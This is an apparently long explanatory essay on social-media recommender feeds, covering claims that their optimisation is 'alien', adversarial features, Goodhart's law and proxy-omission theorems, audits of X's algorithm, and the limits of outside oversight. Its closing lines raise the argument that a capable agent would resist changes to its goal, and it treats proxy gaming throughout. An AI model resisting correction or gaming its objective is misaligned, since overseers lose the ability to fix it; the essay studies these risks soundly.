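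The speech rulings could also make it harder for injured users to sue. Nylah Anderson's mother was able to sue because the Third Circuit treated the recommendation as TikTok's own expression. If other courts decide that a feed only reflects its users' preferences, a company could argue that a harmful video is somebody else's speech and that Section 230 protects it after all. The company would then have a defence against injured users, even though it had lost its constitutional defence against regulation. Courts could avoid this by treating the ranking as a product the company designs, like a carmaker's brakes, rather than as a message, and asking whether the company took enough care. Section 230 might still bar such claims, and the Third and Fourth Circuits already disagree about how far it protects ranking.

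## What it means to call the optimisation alien

In *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within*, the historian Yuval Noah Harari reads "AI" as short for "alien intelligence", because in his view it "thinks, makes decisions and processes information in a fundamentally different way" from people. On this view, familiar comparisons are inadequate, including those judges have made between feeds and newspapers or mirrors. Harari also calls AI an agent and not a tool, arguing that the owner of a printing press decides what to print, whereas an AI can make that decision itself.

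His main example of harm already done is social media. Companies set their algorithms to increase engagement, and by his account the algorithms discovered that the easiest way was to spread hate, fear and greed. Nobody had instructed them to do this, and he doesn't think Mark Zuckerberg or other executives intended it.

Someone who calls a feed alien could be making any of four claims:

- Alien origin: a search process with no mind behind it produced the feed's behaviour.
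- Alien means: the feed relies on features or ideas that people do not use.
- Alien ends: the feed pursues a quantity that no person cares about for its own sake.
- Alien appearance: the feed acts as an agent, but people fail to recognise it as one.

A system can be alien in its origin, means or end without being alien in the other two. If an engineer writes a program that counts comments and puts the most discussed post first, the program's end is alien but its origin and means are not. DeepMind's AlphaZero taught itself chess, so its origin is alien, but its end is winning, which many people share.

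Harari defines "alien" in terms of means, but his social media example doesn't support that definition, because newspaper editors and demagogues knew how to hold attention with anger long before social media existed. If his history is right, the example supports alien origin, because the behaviour appeared without anyone choosing it. It also gives some support to alien ends, since the algorithms increased engagement regardless of the effect on people. His best case for alien appearance comes elsewhere in the interview, where he says that films such as *The Terminator* have made people complacent, because they look for a robot rebellion and see none while AI gains power inside banks and bureaucracies.

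The word "agent" adds less than Harari suggests. Scientific American quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell as saying that AI researchers have for decades "viewed all systems as agents", some of them very simple. Both a feed and a thermostat are agents in that sense.

### A search with no mind behind it

In *An Alien God* (2007), the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that whatever designed living things is stranger than any god people had imagined. Foxes are well built for catching rabbits, which are well built for escaping them. An engineer with a single plan wouldn't build both, but natural selection has no plan. Some genes become more common within each species, and over many generations this produces bodies that look designed.

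Training resembles natural selection in that no engineer designs the numbers inside the network. But dog breeding is a closer comparison, because a company chooses both the training objective and the measure that decides its A/B tests, while nobody chooses what natural selection favours. Breeders who selected pugs for flat faces didn't design the genes involved, and they didn't want dogs that struggle to breathe. But they chose the trait and kept selecting for it after they saw the results. If Harari is right about how feeds came to spread anger, the companies were in much the same position.

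### Features that people do not use

Some of the best evidence for alien means comes from image recognition. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, by the philosopher Cameron Buckner (2020), describes a network that recognised a photograph of a panda. When researchers added a faint pattern that people couldn't see, the network labelled the photograph a gibbon with 99.3% confidence. Researchers first thought such altered inputs, called adversarial examples, exploited quirks of particular networks. They then found that an image altered to fool one network often fooled others, with the others sometimes even giving the same wrong label.

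Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, offered an explanation. They define a feature f as any function that turns an image x into a number, such as how furry the image looks. Suppose that the correct label y is +1 for a cat and −1 for a dog. A feature is useful if it goes with the label on average:

average of y × f(x) > 0

It is robust if this still holds when an adversary makes the most damaging small change δ to each image:

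average of the lowest possible y × f(x + δ) > 0

The shape of a cat's ears is fairly robust, because any change large enough to mislead a network would be visible. A faint texture that happens to go with cats may be just as useful to the network, but an invisible change to the image can reverse it. Ilyas and colleagues call features like this texture non-robust.

To test whether networks learn from such features, they altered ordinary photographs imperceptibly until a trained network put each one in a chosen class. They then labelled each photograph with that class, so a dog that the network now classified as a cat was labelled "cat". They trained a new network on these photographs, nearly all of which look mislabelled to a person, and tested it on ordinary ones. The table shows its accuracy for two standard image collections.

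| What the network learned from | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs with correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered photographs, new class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered photographs, each class always given the same new label | 43.7% | 64.4% |

CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so random guessing would get about 10% right. The bottom row is the most surprising. If every dog in the training set is labelled "cat", a network that learns from ears and tails will call real dogs cats. The network still got 43.7% right, so it must have learned a good deal from features that people can't see.

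Ilyas and colleagues conclude that adversarial examples are a "human" phenomenon, because training a network does not favour a tail over any other pattern that predicts equally well. Any explanation of such a network in terms of ears and tails therefore omits some of the patterns it uses, which adds to the problem of opacity.

Later work limits this conclusion. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) separates out adversarial examples that exploit only a blind spot in one network, not a useful feature, a possibility Ilyas and colleagues had allowed for. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) found that non-robust features were of little use to networks trained in other ways, such as by filling in hidden parts of an image. These features may therefore depend more on how a network is trained than on the cats and dogs in the images.

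Buckner had suggested that a pattern can help prediction without being a real feature of the thing in the picture. You can work out where the sun was from lens flare in a photograph, but the flare comes partly from the lens. Buckner calls patterns like this artifacts. But a pattern isn't an artifact just because people can't see it. Many birds have an extra type of colour receptor and can see striking contrasts in plumage that looks drab to us. To identify artifacts, Buckner proposes checking whether very different methods find the same pattern, and whether changing the pattern changes anything else. He also cites experiments in which people guessed correctly, far more often than chance would predict, how a computer would label images that looked like nonsense, so some machine features are not completely foreign to us.

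None of these experiments involved a recommender, but a recommender could easily learn an artifact. Posts at the top of the screen get more comments partly because more people see them. If last month's feed put parking complaints at the top, the model might learn that parking attracts comments, even though the comments were mostly due to the posts' position. Engineers could check by showing posts in random positions. If parking still predicted comments, the model would have learned something about the users and not only about the old feed.

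### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

Chess provides a test of whether people can learn a machine's ideas. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked inside AlphaZero for ideas that human players did not have. They represented a concept as a list of numbers, v, that picks out a pattern in the network's internal activity, z. For a given position, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero preferred (z⁺) with a worse one it had considered (z⁻), and solved

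minimise the total size of the numbers in v, such that v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻ at every step

The condition requires the pattern to be at least as strong in the better line. Minimising v keeps the concept simple by using as few parts of the network as possible.

This produced many candidates, most of them useless or already familiar. The researchers kept a concept only if an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero didn't already know it and could learn it from examples, which removed most of the candidates. They then discarded 27.1% of the remainder because they could describe those concepts just as well using patterns from human games.

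Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, tried puzzles based on the concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions and tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

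The grandmasters' combined score rose from 25% to 47%. They improved on eight of the thirteen concepts, stayed level on three and got worse on two. In one puzzle, AlphaZero attacks with a bishop solely to make the opponent push a pawn, then retreats the bishop to the square where the grandmaster would have put it immediately. The pawn's new position makes a later queen sacrifice work. One grandmaster called an idea from the same concept useful but "not natural".

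With four players and no comparison group, the study can't show how much of the improvement came from learning the concepts. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the players may just have started looking for more unusual moves. But if the result holds, some of AlphaZero's methods were alien only in that no human had thought of them yet.

Much of what AlphaZero learned is familiar to humans rather than alien. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that researchers could recover many human chess concepts from the network, although it had never seen a human game and nothing in its training rewarded playing like a person. Humans and AlphaZero are very different learners, but they apparently arrived at some of the same ideas because those ideas help to win.

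Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) give a less reassuring account of a different chess network in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*. They tested whether they could tell from the network's internal activity that a position involved a human concept, such as control of the centre. In the early layers they were right up to 85% of the time, but by layer 15 of 18 this had usually fallen to between 50% and 65%. They call the deeper layers increasingly alien. That may be so, but the disappearance of a human concept doesn't show that an alien one has replaced it. The deeper layers have to produce a move, and they may drop information that earlier layers have already used.

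### Do different networks end up alike?

In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis. They argued that networks represent the world in increasingly similar ways as they improve, even if one learns from images and another from text. They suggested that the networks are approaching a shared statistical model of reality. If human brains are approaching it too, capable systems should become less alien over time. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence "overwhelming" and says it extends to the human brain, but adds that nobody agrees on what the representations are converging to.

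Some of the apparent convergence came from the way researchers measured it. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) points out that larger networks can look more alike by chance. Many similarity scores rise with the number of dimensions in a representation, even if the two representations are unrelated. Researchers also often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 12-layer networks give 144 chances of a good match, and two 48-layer networks give 2,304.

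Gröger and colleagues corrected for this by shuffling the data, so that a picture of a dog might be paired with a caption about a bus. Any similarity that remained had to be chance, so they counted only similarity above that level. Most of the convergence in overall structure then disappeared. The networks still matched on which items were close neighbours, but not on how far apart they were. In a feed, two networks might both place the parking complaint near other local disputes but differ in how far they place it from the cooking clip. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) also locates the convergence in structure rather than geometry. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) cites evidence that networks trained from different random starting points still differ measurably.

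*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects to inferring a single underlying reality from similarities between networks, since networks may also share spurious correlations. Adversarial examples are another difficulty for this inference because they transfer from one network to another. Ilyas and colleagues attribute the transfer to networks learning the same features that people can't see, and if they are right, networks can become more like each other without becoming more like us.

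A stronger reason to doubt that a feed's means are very alien is that its models learn mainly from what people do, whereas AlphaZero was trained without any human games. A model that badly misrepresented what attracts people would make bad predictions, and the company would replace it.

Even so, a system can predict people without understanding anything the way they do. An insurer's mortality tables are based entirely on data about human lives, but they don't capture what death means to anyone. Similarly, a feed might choose posts using half-second pauses in scrolling that users never notice making. Those pauses are human behaviour, but no friend would use them to choose a post for you.

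### Numbers that nobody wants for themselves

If "end" means only a feed's objective, alien ends are much easier to find in a feed than alien means. The user may want entertainment and the company wants revenue, but nobody wants the two-post feed's weighted sum for its own sake.

Many human organisations also pursue numbers that nobody values in themselves. A call centre may try to shorten its average call, but its staff have other concerns, and most would stay on the line with a caller who was having a heart attack. The two-post formula includes only what engineers put into it, so the parking complaint still scores 1.10 even if it is about to end a friendship between neighbours. X's penalties for predicted blocks and reports account for a little of what the formula leaves out, but only through predictions of other clicks.

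This has nothing to do with neural networks, since a clerk who applied the formula with a pencil would produce the same ranking. But the clerk might refuse to apply it, and the software has no mechanism for refusing.

### Crook's argument about unrecognised agents

The philosopher Barnaby Crook develops the claim about appearance in most detail in *Risks Deriving from the Agential Profiles of Modern AI Systems*. Crook argues that recommenders have the traits that make an agent hard to deal with, but lack most of the traits that let people notice they are dealing with one.

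Crook begins with eight dimensions of agency drawn from philosophy, biology, psychology, social science and AI research. The example is a video recommender trained by reinforcement learning to maximise watch time over a long horizon.

| Dimension | Meaning | Recommender's score | Helps people recognise an agent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Starts actions without a prompt | Low to moderate | Yes |
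| Goal-directedness | Reliably brings about particular results | High | Yes |
| Reflexivity | Reflects on its goals and reasons | Very low | No |
| Structural coherence | Its parts work together | High | No |
| Embodiment | Has a body in an environment | Very low | Yes |
| Flexibility | Adapts its behaviour to the context | Moderate to high | No |
| Learning | Changes with experience | Fairly high | No |
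| Temporal coherence | Coordinates earlier and later actions | Low to moderate | Yes |

Crook uses "recognise" to mean a judgement that people make automatically, mostly in response to things that move by themselves and persist over time. The recommender scores low on three of the four traits that trigger this judgement. It scores high on goal-directedness, but people generally need some combination of the traits before they see an agent.

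Crook uses "negotiating" an agent's agency to mean continuing to achieve your own goals while you interact with it. For example, a runner who meets a growling dog takes warning from its body and slows down or chooses another path. A recommender that learns quickly and adapts to each user can also interfere with someone's goals, but nothing about it prompts the same caution.

This is dangerous only if the system is adversarial. Crook defines system A as adversarial towards B if A behaves as though it were maximising a measure whose value depends on B acting against B's own higher-order goals. Higher-order goals are those that people choose on reflection and pursue over time, such as looking after their health. An action goes against such a goal if it makes success less likely than a reasonable alternative would. The "as though" means A needn't intend harm or represent B's goals.

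Under this definition, a feed is adversarial towards some people at some times. An extra hour of viewing counts the same whether the user had planned a free evening or was trying to get to sleep. The feed gains from a conflict with the user's goals only when the extra viewing interferes with those goals.

Crook then sets four conditions under which the whole pattern of traits helps explain a harm, and applies them to what he calls digital addiction. The first is that users are harmed by acting against their own higher-order goals. Crook cites studies in which many users say they spend more time on these platforms than they would like, and a review that links excessive use to poor mental health. The studies are directly relevant because they concern a conflict between what people do and what they want. The review is weaker evidence, since people who are already unhappy may use their phones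 more.

The system must also be adversarial in the sense defined. Crook relies on the advertising business model and on research showing how well recommenders hold attention, both of which make it likely that feeds act as though they were maximising time spent. But Crook accepts that this makes feeds adversarial only if the extra time conflicts with users' goals, so the evidence on unwanted use has to support this condition too.

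Next, the harm must depend on the system's agent-like abilities, so that a feed without them would have done less damage. Crook cites one study linking recommenders to excessive use of video sites and another linking personalisation to attachment and addictive behaviour. These links don't establish the cause, because heavy users may see more recommendations. The experiment on X is better evidence, because people randomly assigned to switch from the chronological to the algorithmic feed used X more. But more use isn't necessarily harm. Slot machines, which have hardly any of the abilities in the table, also keep people playing against their own interests.

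Finally, the harm must depend on the user's failure to recognise the system as an agent. Crook calls this the most contentious condition and concedes that the support for it is "merely suggestive". That support consists of studies in which people reacted differently to a system depending on whether researchers called it, for example, an algorithm or an AI. The studies do not show that people who see a feed as an agent use it more carefully.

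There is also some evidence against this condition. Companion chatbots present themselves as someone, and people still stayed to answer when the chatbots made them feel guilty for leaving. Many users already say that their feed "wants" to keep them scrolling, and they keep scrolling. Crook can reply that saying this is different from the automatic judgement that makes a runner slow down for a dog. But that reply weakens the case for Crook's own proposal that the law might require companies to tell users they are dealing with a partly agent-like system, because a written notice changes what people know but may not trigger an automatic judgement. A company could test this by comparing users whose feed has a moving face that visibly chooses each post with users who see only a notice or a clock.

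The term "addiction" is disputed. The World Health Organization's classification of diseases includes gaming disorder but has no equivalent for social media, and critics worry that using the term means treating a common habit as an illness. Crook could make the argument without the term, since much of it concerns habits that people form without noticing and later regret. The argument would then explain a less dramatic harm that affects many more people.

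### The companies behind the word

Harari's critics can accept much of this and still object that "alien" directs attention away from the companies whose business decisions produced the result. In his own account, people gave the algorithms the task of raising engagement. Companies could also change that task, as YouTube did when it replaced clicks with watch time.

Narayanan and his fellow computer scientist Sayash Kapoor make a broader case against this way of talking in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compare AI to transformative technologies such as electricity and the internet, rather than to a separate species, and argue that people can and should stay in control of it. Calling a feed normal technology in this sense doesn't require accepting their forecast that AI's effects will take decades to unfold. The description fits the parts of a feed that people set directly, such as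 the comment weight, but it fits less well where a company keeps a new version because it won an A/B test and nobody knows why it won. Calling such a feed normal can make the company seem to understand it better than it does, though calling it alien can obscure how much the company decided.

In *Captivating Algorithms* (2019), the anthropologist Nick Seaver suggested thinking of recommenders as traps. A trap is built around the habits of a particular animal, so it contains a kind of knowledge about its prey. It works while the hunter is away, and the animal doesn't recognise it as a hunter. Seaver had studied people who build music recommenders in the United States, and found that they had moved from judging a system by how accurately it predicted ratings to judging it by whether users stayed.

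Comparing a feed to a trap explains why it might catch people off guard even if it isn't an agent, and keeps attention on the people who built it. It also explains why so much of what a feed has learned is about us. The comparison is unfair in that people often enjoy what they find in a feed and can leave. It also gives the companies too much credit, because a hunter usually knows how the trap catches its prey, while the people who build a feed may not know how it works.

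## Why engagement is a poor proxy, and what overseers can see of it

A company could understand its feed completely and still get results that nobody wanted. In the two-post feed, the parking complaint will come first even if every prediction is accurate and every sum is correct, because the formula counts comments but not the quarrel's effect on the neighbours. The fault lies in the choice of what to count, and people outside the company can see only part of that choice.

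### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart remarked that a statistical pattern usually breaks down once people rely on it to control something. In the popular version of Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes four mechanisms behind the law that David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant identified, and all of them can occur in a feed.

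Regressional Goodhart needs only an imperfect correlation between the measure and the goal. A coach who picks basketball players by height alone gets tall players rather than the best ones, and a feed that picks posts by comments gets some that drew comments only because people had to ask what they meant. In extremal Goodhart, the measure tracks the goal within the usual range but not beyond it. Ten comments under a neighbour's post may be a good sign, while four hundred probably mean a fight. Causal Goodhart occurs when the measure and the goal are correlated but raising the measure doesn't advance the goal. Friends comment on each other's posts, but provoking comments doesn't make people friends. In adversarial Goodhart, people learn what the measure rewards and exploit it, for example by ending every post with a question to draw comments.

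*Embedded Agency* treats the regressional kind as the easiest to handle, since a statistician can allow for a noisy measure. The extremal kind is more worrying because behaviour can change sharply with little or no warning.

How much harm follows depends on how often the measure is wildly wrong. Write the measure as M = G + ξ, where G is the goal and ξ is the gap between them. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, proved that the outcome depends on the tail of ξ, meaning how common very large gaps are. They call the law weak if pushing the measure further is useless for the goal, and strong if it does harm. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, add a benign form. If G and ξ both follow a bell curve and G varies more, then for a high threshold m

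average G when M is above m ≈ (a + c) / (a + b + 2c) × m

where a is the variance of the goal, b the variance of the gap and c their covariance. With a = 4, b = 1 and c = 0, four-fifths of every extra point on the measure is real. Among the very highest scores, the measure says less and less about which post is better, but the goal keeps rising all the same.

If the gap between engagement and value has a heavy tail, a few posts have enormous gaps and take the top places. In one of Majka and El-Mhamdi's examples, large gaps also tend to go with low value, and the average value of the highest-scoring items falls towards zero. A feed may or may not follow this pattern, and finding out would require data on how far engagement overstates the value of its most engaging posts.

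### A theorem about what the formula leaves out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, modelled what happens when a proxy omits something a person cares about. The person values several attributes of the world, which all draw on a limited resource such as users' attention, but the designer can include only some of them in the proxy. If optimisation converges, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest possible value. Until then, the system can raise its score by reducing an omitted attribute and using the freed resource for one the proxy includes.

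Suppose a feed has two attributes, engagement (E) and goodwill between neighbours (W). People value both equally, so the total value is E + W, but the formula includes only E. Limited attention constrains them to E² + W² = 100, so each extra point of engagement reduces goodwill by more than the last.

| Stage | Engagement (counted) | Goodwill (omitted) | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2.8 | 9.6 | 12.4 |
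| Early gains | 6 | 8 | 14 |
| Past the peak | 8 | 6 | 14 |
| Late gains | 9.6 | 2.8 | 12.4 |
| Maximum engagement | 10 | 0 | 10 |

The total peaks at about 14.1, when each attribute is at about 7.1. After that it falls, and the last 0.4-point gain in engagement comes with a 2.8-point loss of goodwill. A company that watches only engagement sees improvement at every stage. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's own recommender example has four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. Whichever two they put into the proxy, total value eventually fell below its starting level.

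Their main theorem is stronger because it puts no limit on the harm. In the table, the damage stops when goodwill reaches zero. If goodwill could keep falling below zero as neighbours became enemies, and each drop freed attention for more quarrels, the total could fall without limit.

The result depends on several assumptions. If engagement and goodwill didn't compete for attention, the feed could raise one without lowering the other. If the formula gave goodwill even a third of the weight of engagement, the system would stop with engagement at about 9.5 and goodwill at about 3.2, for a total of 12.6, slightly better than at the start. If people valued a point of engagement ten times as much as a point of goodwill, the total would rise from 37.6 to 100, and sacrificing the goodwill would be the right decision. If the engineers stopped optimising when engagement reached 8, everyone would be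 better off than before. Real feeds don't fully meet these assumptions. X's formula, for example, includes penalties for predicted blocks and reports.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that people can keep improving the outcome by revising the proxy so that it always includes whatever matters most at that moment. This works if the system wastes nothing and changes the world slowly compared with how fast people react. In the example, someone would have to add goodwill to the formula when the two columns became equal. But they would need to see the goodwill column to do that, and goodwill was probably missing from the formula because nobody knew how to measure it.

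A proxy that includes everything can still fail. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) considers a proxy that is correct except that it also gives a small reward for a step on the way to the goal. In its example, an agent that receives a twentieth of the final reward for waiting at this step will wait there indefinitely, because reaching the goal is followed by a long period with little reward. Comments on the parking complaint might likewise be a step towards solving the parking problem, but a system rewarded for each comment gains more if nobody ever solves it.

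### What Twitter users said they wanted to see

These results come from models, so they don't show how far engagement and value diverge on a real platform. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, measured this on Twitter in February 2023. They recruited 806 American users, who installed a browser extension that hid the page while it copied the first ten tweets Twitter's algorithm had chosen for them. The researchers also collected the ten latest tweets from the accounts each person followed. Participants then judged all of these tweets in random order, without being told which list each came from, and said whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

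The table gives the effect of the algorithm compared with the chronological list, in standard deviations.

| Outcome | All tweets | Political tweets only |
|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Hostility towards the other political side | not applicable | +0.24 |
| Reader's opinion of the other side | not applicable | −0.17 |
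| Whether the reader wanted to see such tweets | +0.06 | −0.18 |

The bottom row matters most here. Twitter's own tests had found that people spent more time on the site with the algorithm than without it, yet they liked its choices only slightly better overall and liked its political choices less. Engagement was therefore a weak guide to what users wanted. For political tweets it was misleading, which an average over all tweets would have hidden.

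The study has limits. It captured one moment, and its participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general. The algorithm had also already influenced whom they followed, so it affected the chronological list too.

Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, found a similar gap using a different measure. They asked 715 American users of X about 19 basic values, such as tradition and caring for others, and used a language model to detect the same values in posts. The correlation between how users and their feeds ranked these values, where 1 would mean identical rankings, was 0.30 for posts from accounts people followed but −0.15 for the posts that the algorithm promoted from among these.

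Epstein and colleagues suspect that replies explain the mismatch. The posts people liked and reposted fitted their values, but the posts they replied to fitted much less well, and for Democrats the correlation was slightly negative. If people reply to what they object to and the formula weights replies heavily, the feed will show them more of it, as in the two-post feed with its comment weight of 10. The researchers haven't tested this explanation by experiment, and replies made up only 6.8% of the engagement they recorded. In a second study, the promoted posts fitted Republicans' values slightly, while the mismatch for Democrats remained.

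### Wanting and wanting to want

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished first-order desires, such as a smoker's desire for a cigarette, from second-order desires, such as the smoker's wish not to want one. Brown (2025), in *Recommended Selves*, argues that feeds frustrate second-order desires by design, because they rely on behaviour that doesn't reveal such desires. Suppose someone scrolling a feed stops at a video for twelve seconds. They may enjoy such videos, or find them eye-catching but a waste of time. They may be watching in disgust, or a spouse may have started talking to them. The feed records the same twelve seconds in each case. Brown takes the point from the economist Amartya Sen, who argued in the 1970s that one can't work out people's preferences from their choices alone.

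Interruptions by spouses cancel out over millions of views because they happen during videos of every kind. Watching in disgust causes a more serious error, because particular kinds of video provoke it, and the feed will keep overrating those videos however much data it has.

Behaviour can reveal second-order desires if people have a way to act on them. Brown describes an experiment by the economists Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song, who let people set limits on their phone use that they couldn't easily override. Nobody paid them to do so, but 78% set limits that restricted their use and kept them into the final weeks. Screen time fell by 22 minutes a day. Scrolling and setting a limit were both choices, but a feed that learns only from scrolling misses the evidence from the limits.

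*Like It or Not* (Khosrowi and Beck, 2026) makes a more basic objection. The usual justification for recommenders is that they estimate what people prefer, and that people are better off when they get it. Khosrowi and Beck argue that research on recommenders has no coherent account of how choices, preferences and welfare are related, and relies on economic theories that later work has undermined. They therefore doubt that recommenders have real information about the preferences that matter for welfare. A feed can still benefit people, for example by showing them a recipe they are glad to have, but a company can't cite the time people spend with its feed as proof that the feed is good for them.

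### Can surveys repair the proxy?

Platforms can reply that they no longer rely on clicks alone. Milli and colleagues cite a workshop of 18 experts from seven major platforms, who agreed that many platforms train models to predict how users would answer survey questions about a post, and use the predictions in ranking. The experts also agreed that using these predictions can make users more likely to return, so users' stated preferences need not conflict with the company's interests. Brown reproduces a simplified formula that subtracts points for probable clickbait, fake accounts and low-quality news.

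This is a serious answer, but its strength depends on how much weight the surveys get. Suppose a model predicts that 70% of users would call the cooking clip worth seeing and 30% would say the same of the parking complaint. If the survey term has weight w, the clip scores 0.50 + 0.7w and the complaint 1.10 + 0.3w, so the clip ranks first only if w is above 1.5. With a weight of 1, the complaint would still rank first, though the company could truthfully say that it uses surveys. According to Milli and colleagues, engagement still dominates ranking decisions, partly because survey answers are rare and so harder to predict.

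A predicted survey answer is also a proxy. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (2022) warns that formally asking people for their preferences demands a lot of them, and that they may misstate their views to get better recommendations. Even honest answers can have drawbacks. When Milli and colleagues re-sorted each user's tweets by what that user had asked for, the lists became less angry and less partisan. But most of the hostility that disappeared was directed at the user's own side, while hostility towards the other side stayed at about the same level.

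### What published code reveals

To check the survey defence, an overseer would need to know w. Publishing the code would seem the obvious way to reveal it, and X has published more of its code than other large platforms. The releases settle some questions about how the feed works. In the 2026 version, for instance, X scores each post independently of the other candidates, so the ranking model can't be choosing one post to prepare the user for the next.

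Bekavac and Mayer sorted the parts of the 2025 release by how much an outsider can learn about them. A few are fully open, such as a rule that removes posts more than 48 hours old. For others, the code includes only the mechanism without the numbers, a request to an outside service, or a name. An auditor can only partly determine, for example, what X does with its label for each post's political leaning. According to a comment in the code, the label doesn't affect recommendations, and Bekavac and Mayer found nothing in the release that contradicts this. But the system can also count how many left-leaning and right-leaning posts each user receives, and an auditor can't tell from the code whether X has switched this on or what it does with the counts.

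One unanswered question is which kinds of engagement X has set the system to maximise, and this is the main question for anyone asking about the feed's objective. According to CSMaP's *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm*, the most useful discovery after Twitter's 2023 code release was probably a file of explanatory notes that listed the weights. X's notes on its 2026 code give the formula without the values of the weights.

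Outsiders also can't confirm that the published code is what the company runs. Elon Musk said in 2023 that the algorithm would change every 24 to 48 hours, but the repository that Bekavac and Mayer studied has had only two substantial updates since its release. PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* reported in January 2026 that Musk had promised a release every four weeks for the new repository. Even on that schedule, auditors would usually be reading old code.

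### What audits and data access add

Outside audits, such as those by Milli and Epstein and their colleagues, avoid this problem because they examine what the live feed shows. They can establish that the feed promotes anger, and how strongly, but not why. The step that selects candidates, the ranking weights or a boost for paying accounts could each produce the same result. Bekavac and Mayer recommend combining audits, which establish the effect, with code, which narrows down where it could arise.

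Audits are also bad at finding rare harms. If a feed endangers one user in a thousand, a random sample of 806 people has about a 45% chance of including no affected users. On a platform with 100 million users, the same fault would affect 100,000 people.

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) gives overseers more information than volunteers can collect with browser extensions. Its strictest rules apply to services that at least 10% of the EU's population use each month. Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*, reports that the European Commission added ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox to this group in August 2026. Companies in the group must explain the main factors in their recommendations in plain language, carry out yearly assessments of the risks their services create, and pay for independent audits. Regulators can also demand an explanation of how a recommender works. Outsiders can learn from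 the published reports which dangers a company admits to and what it says it is doing about them. But Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, describe the reports as long, legalistic and often hard to understand. The publication that ran their article built an AI tool to help people search them.

Article 40 of the Act also lets approved researchers request data that platforms don't publish, if they need it to study risks to society. Such data could answer questions that audits can't, such as how a change to the feed affected millions of people over a year. But the law doesn't define "data", and Annabell (2026) argues in *Regulating a floating signifier* that platforms exploit this by offering only aggregated, anonymous figures in categories they have chosen themselves. Those figures couldn't show whether a feed changes its users'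 tastes or discovers them, because the difference shows up only in individual sessions. Article 40 neither mentions nor rules out requests for source code.

Enforcement has been slow. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for failing to give researchers access to data. In July 2026 it accepted X's plan to comply and gave the company six months to carry it out, according to Executive Digest's *Plataforma X tem seis meses para cumprir exigências da UE de transparência* (2026).

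### Looking inside the ranking model

Even with the weights and the logs, an overseer wouldn't know why the model predicts so many comments on the parking complaint. Interpretability researchers, who study what a network's internal activity represents, could test possible explanations by suppressing parts of that activity, as Anthropic did with Claude Fable 5's representation of a grader.

The groups these systems find may not match any category people use. Brown recalls that in 2018 some Black Netflix users thought it was choosing films for them by race. Netflix replied that it doesn't ask users their race. Both could be right, since a model can form a group that largely matches race from viewing patterns alone. It could also form a group around something nobody has a word for, and an overseer who checks only for race, age and sex would miss it.

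Outsiders can practise on the small model that X has released, but it has only two layers and may not have learned what the full model has. Understanding the full model would still not be enough to judge the feed, because the weights that turn predictions into a ranking and the effects on users are both outside the model.

### Does it help to say what the feed wants?

When overseers can see so little, they may be tempted to fill in the missing detail by assuming that the system "wants engagement", and this often works. Milli and colleagues wrote down their predictions before collecting any data. They assumed that the algorithm favours whatever provokes a reaction, so they expected it to promote emotional, partisan and hostile tweets, and it did. They also expected it to leave readers happier and less angry, because companies test their feeds for whether people return. Readers did come away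 happier, but also angrier, sadder and more anxious. Knowing what the company selects for helped the researchers predict what the feed would promote, but not how people would feel after reading it.

The assumption is least reliable in situations that neither the model nor the observer has met before. Suppose a river is about to flood the street and a neighbour posts a warning. The model has learned from a year of recipes and parking complaints, so it may give this unfamiliar post a low chance of a comment, and the feed may leave it at the bottom until the street floods. Someone who thinks the feed wants comments would expect the warning at the top, because everyone will reply to it. Engineers could find out in advance how the live model scores such posts by running invented flood warnings through it. An outsider could try this on X's small model, but would have to guess whether the real one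 would score them the same way.

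## Who can correct the system, and what resists correction

If engineers find that the live model leaves flood warnings at the bottom, they can fix it in an afternoon, for example by pinning official warnings to the top of the feed. Nothing in the two-post feed would prevent this. Other corrections may be harder. AI safety researchers have long argued that a capable agent with a goal would have a reason to stop people from changing that goal. Even if the system doesn't resist, the company may not want the change, and outsiders may lack the power to insist on it.

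### Why an agent might protect its off switch

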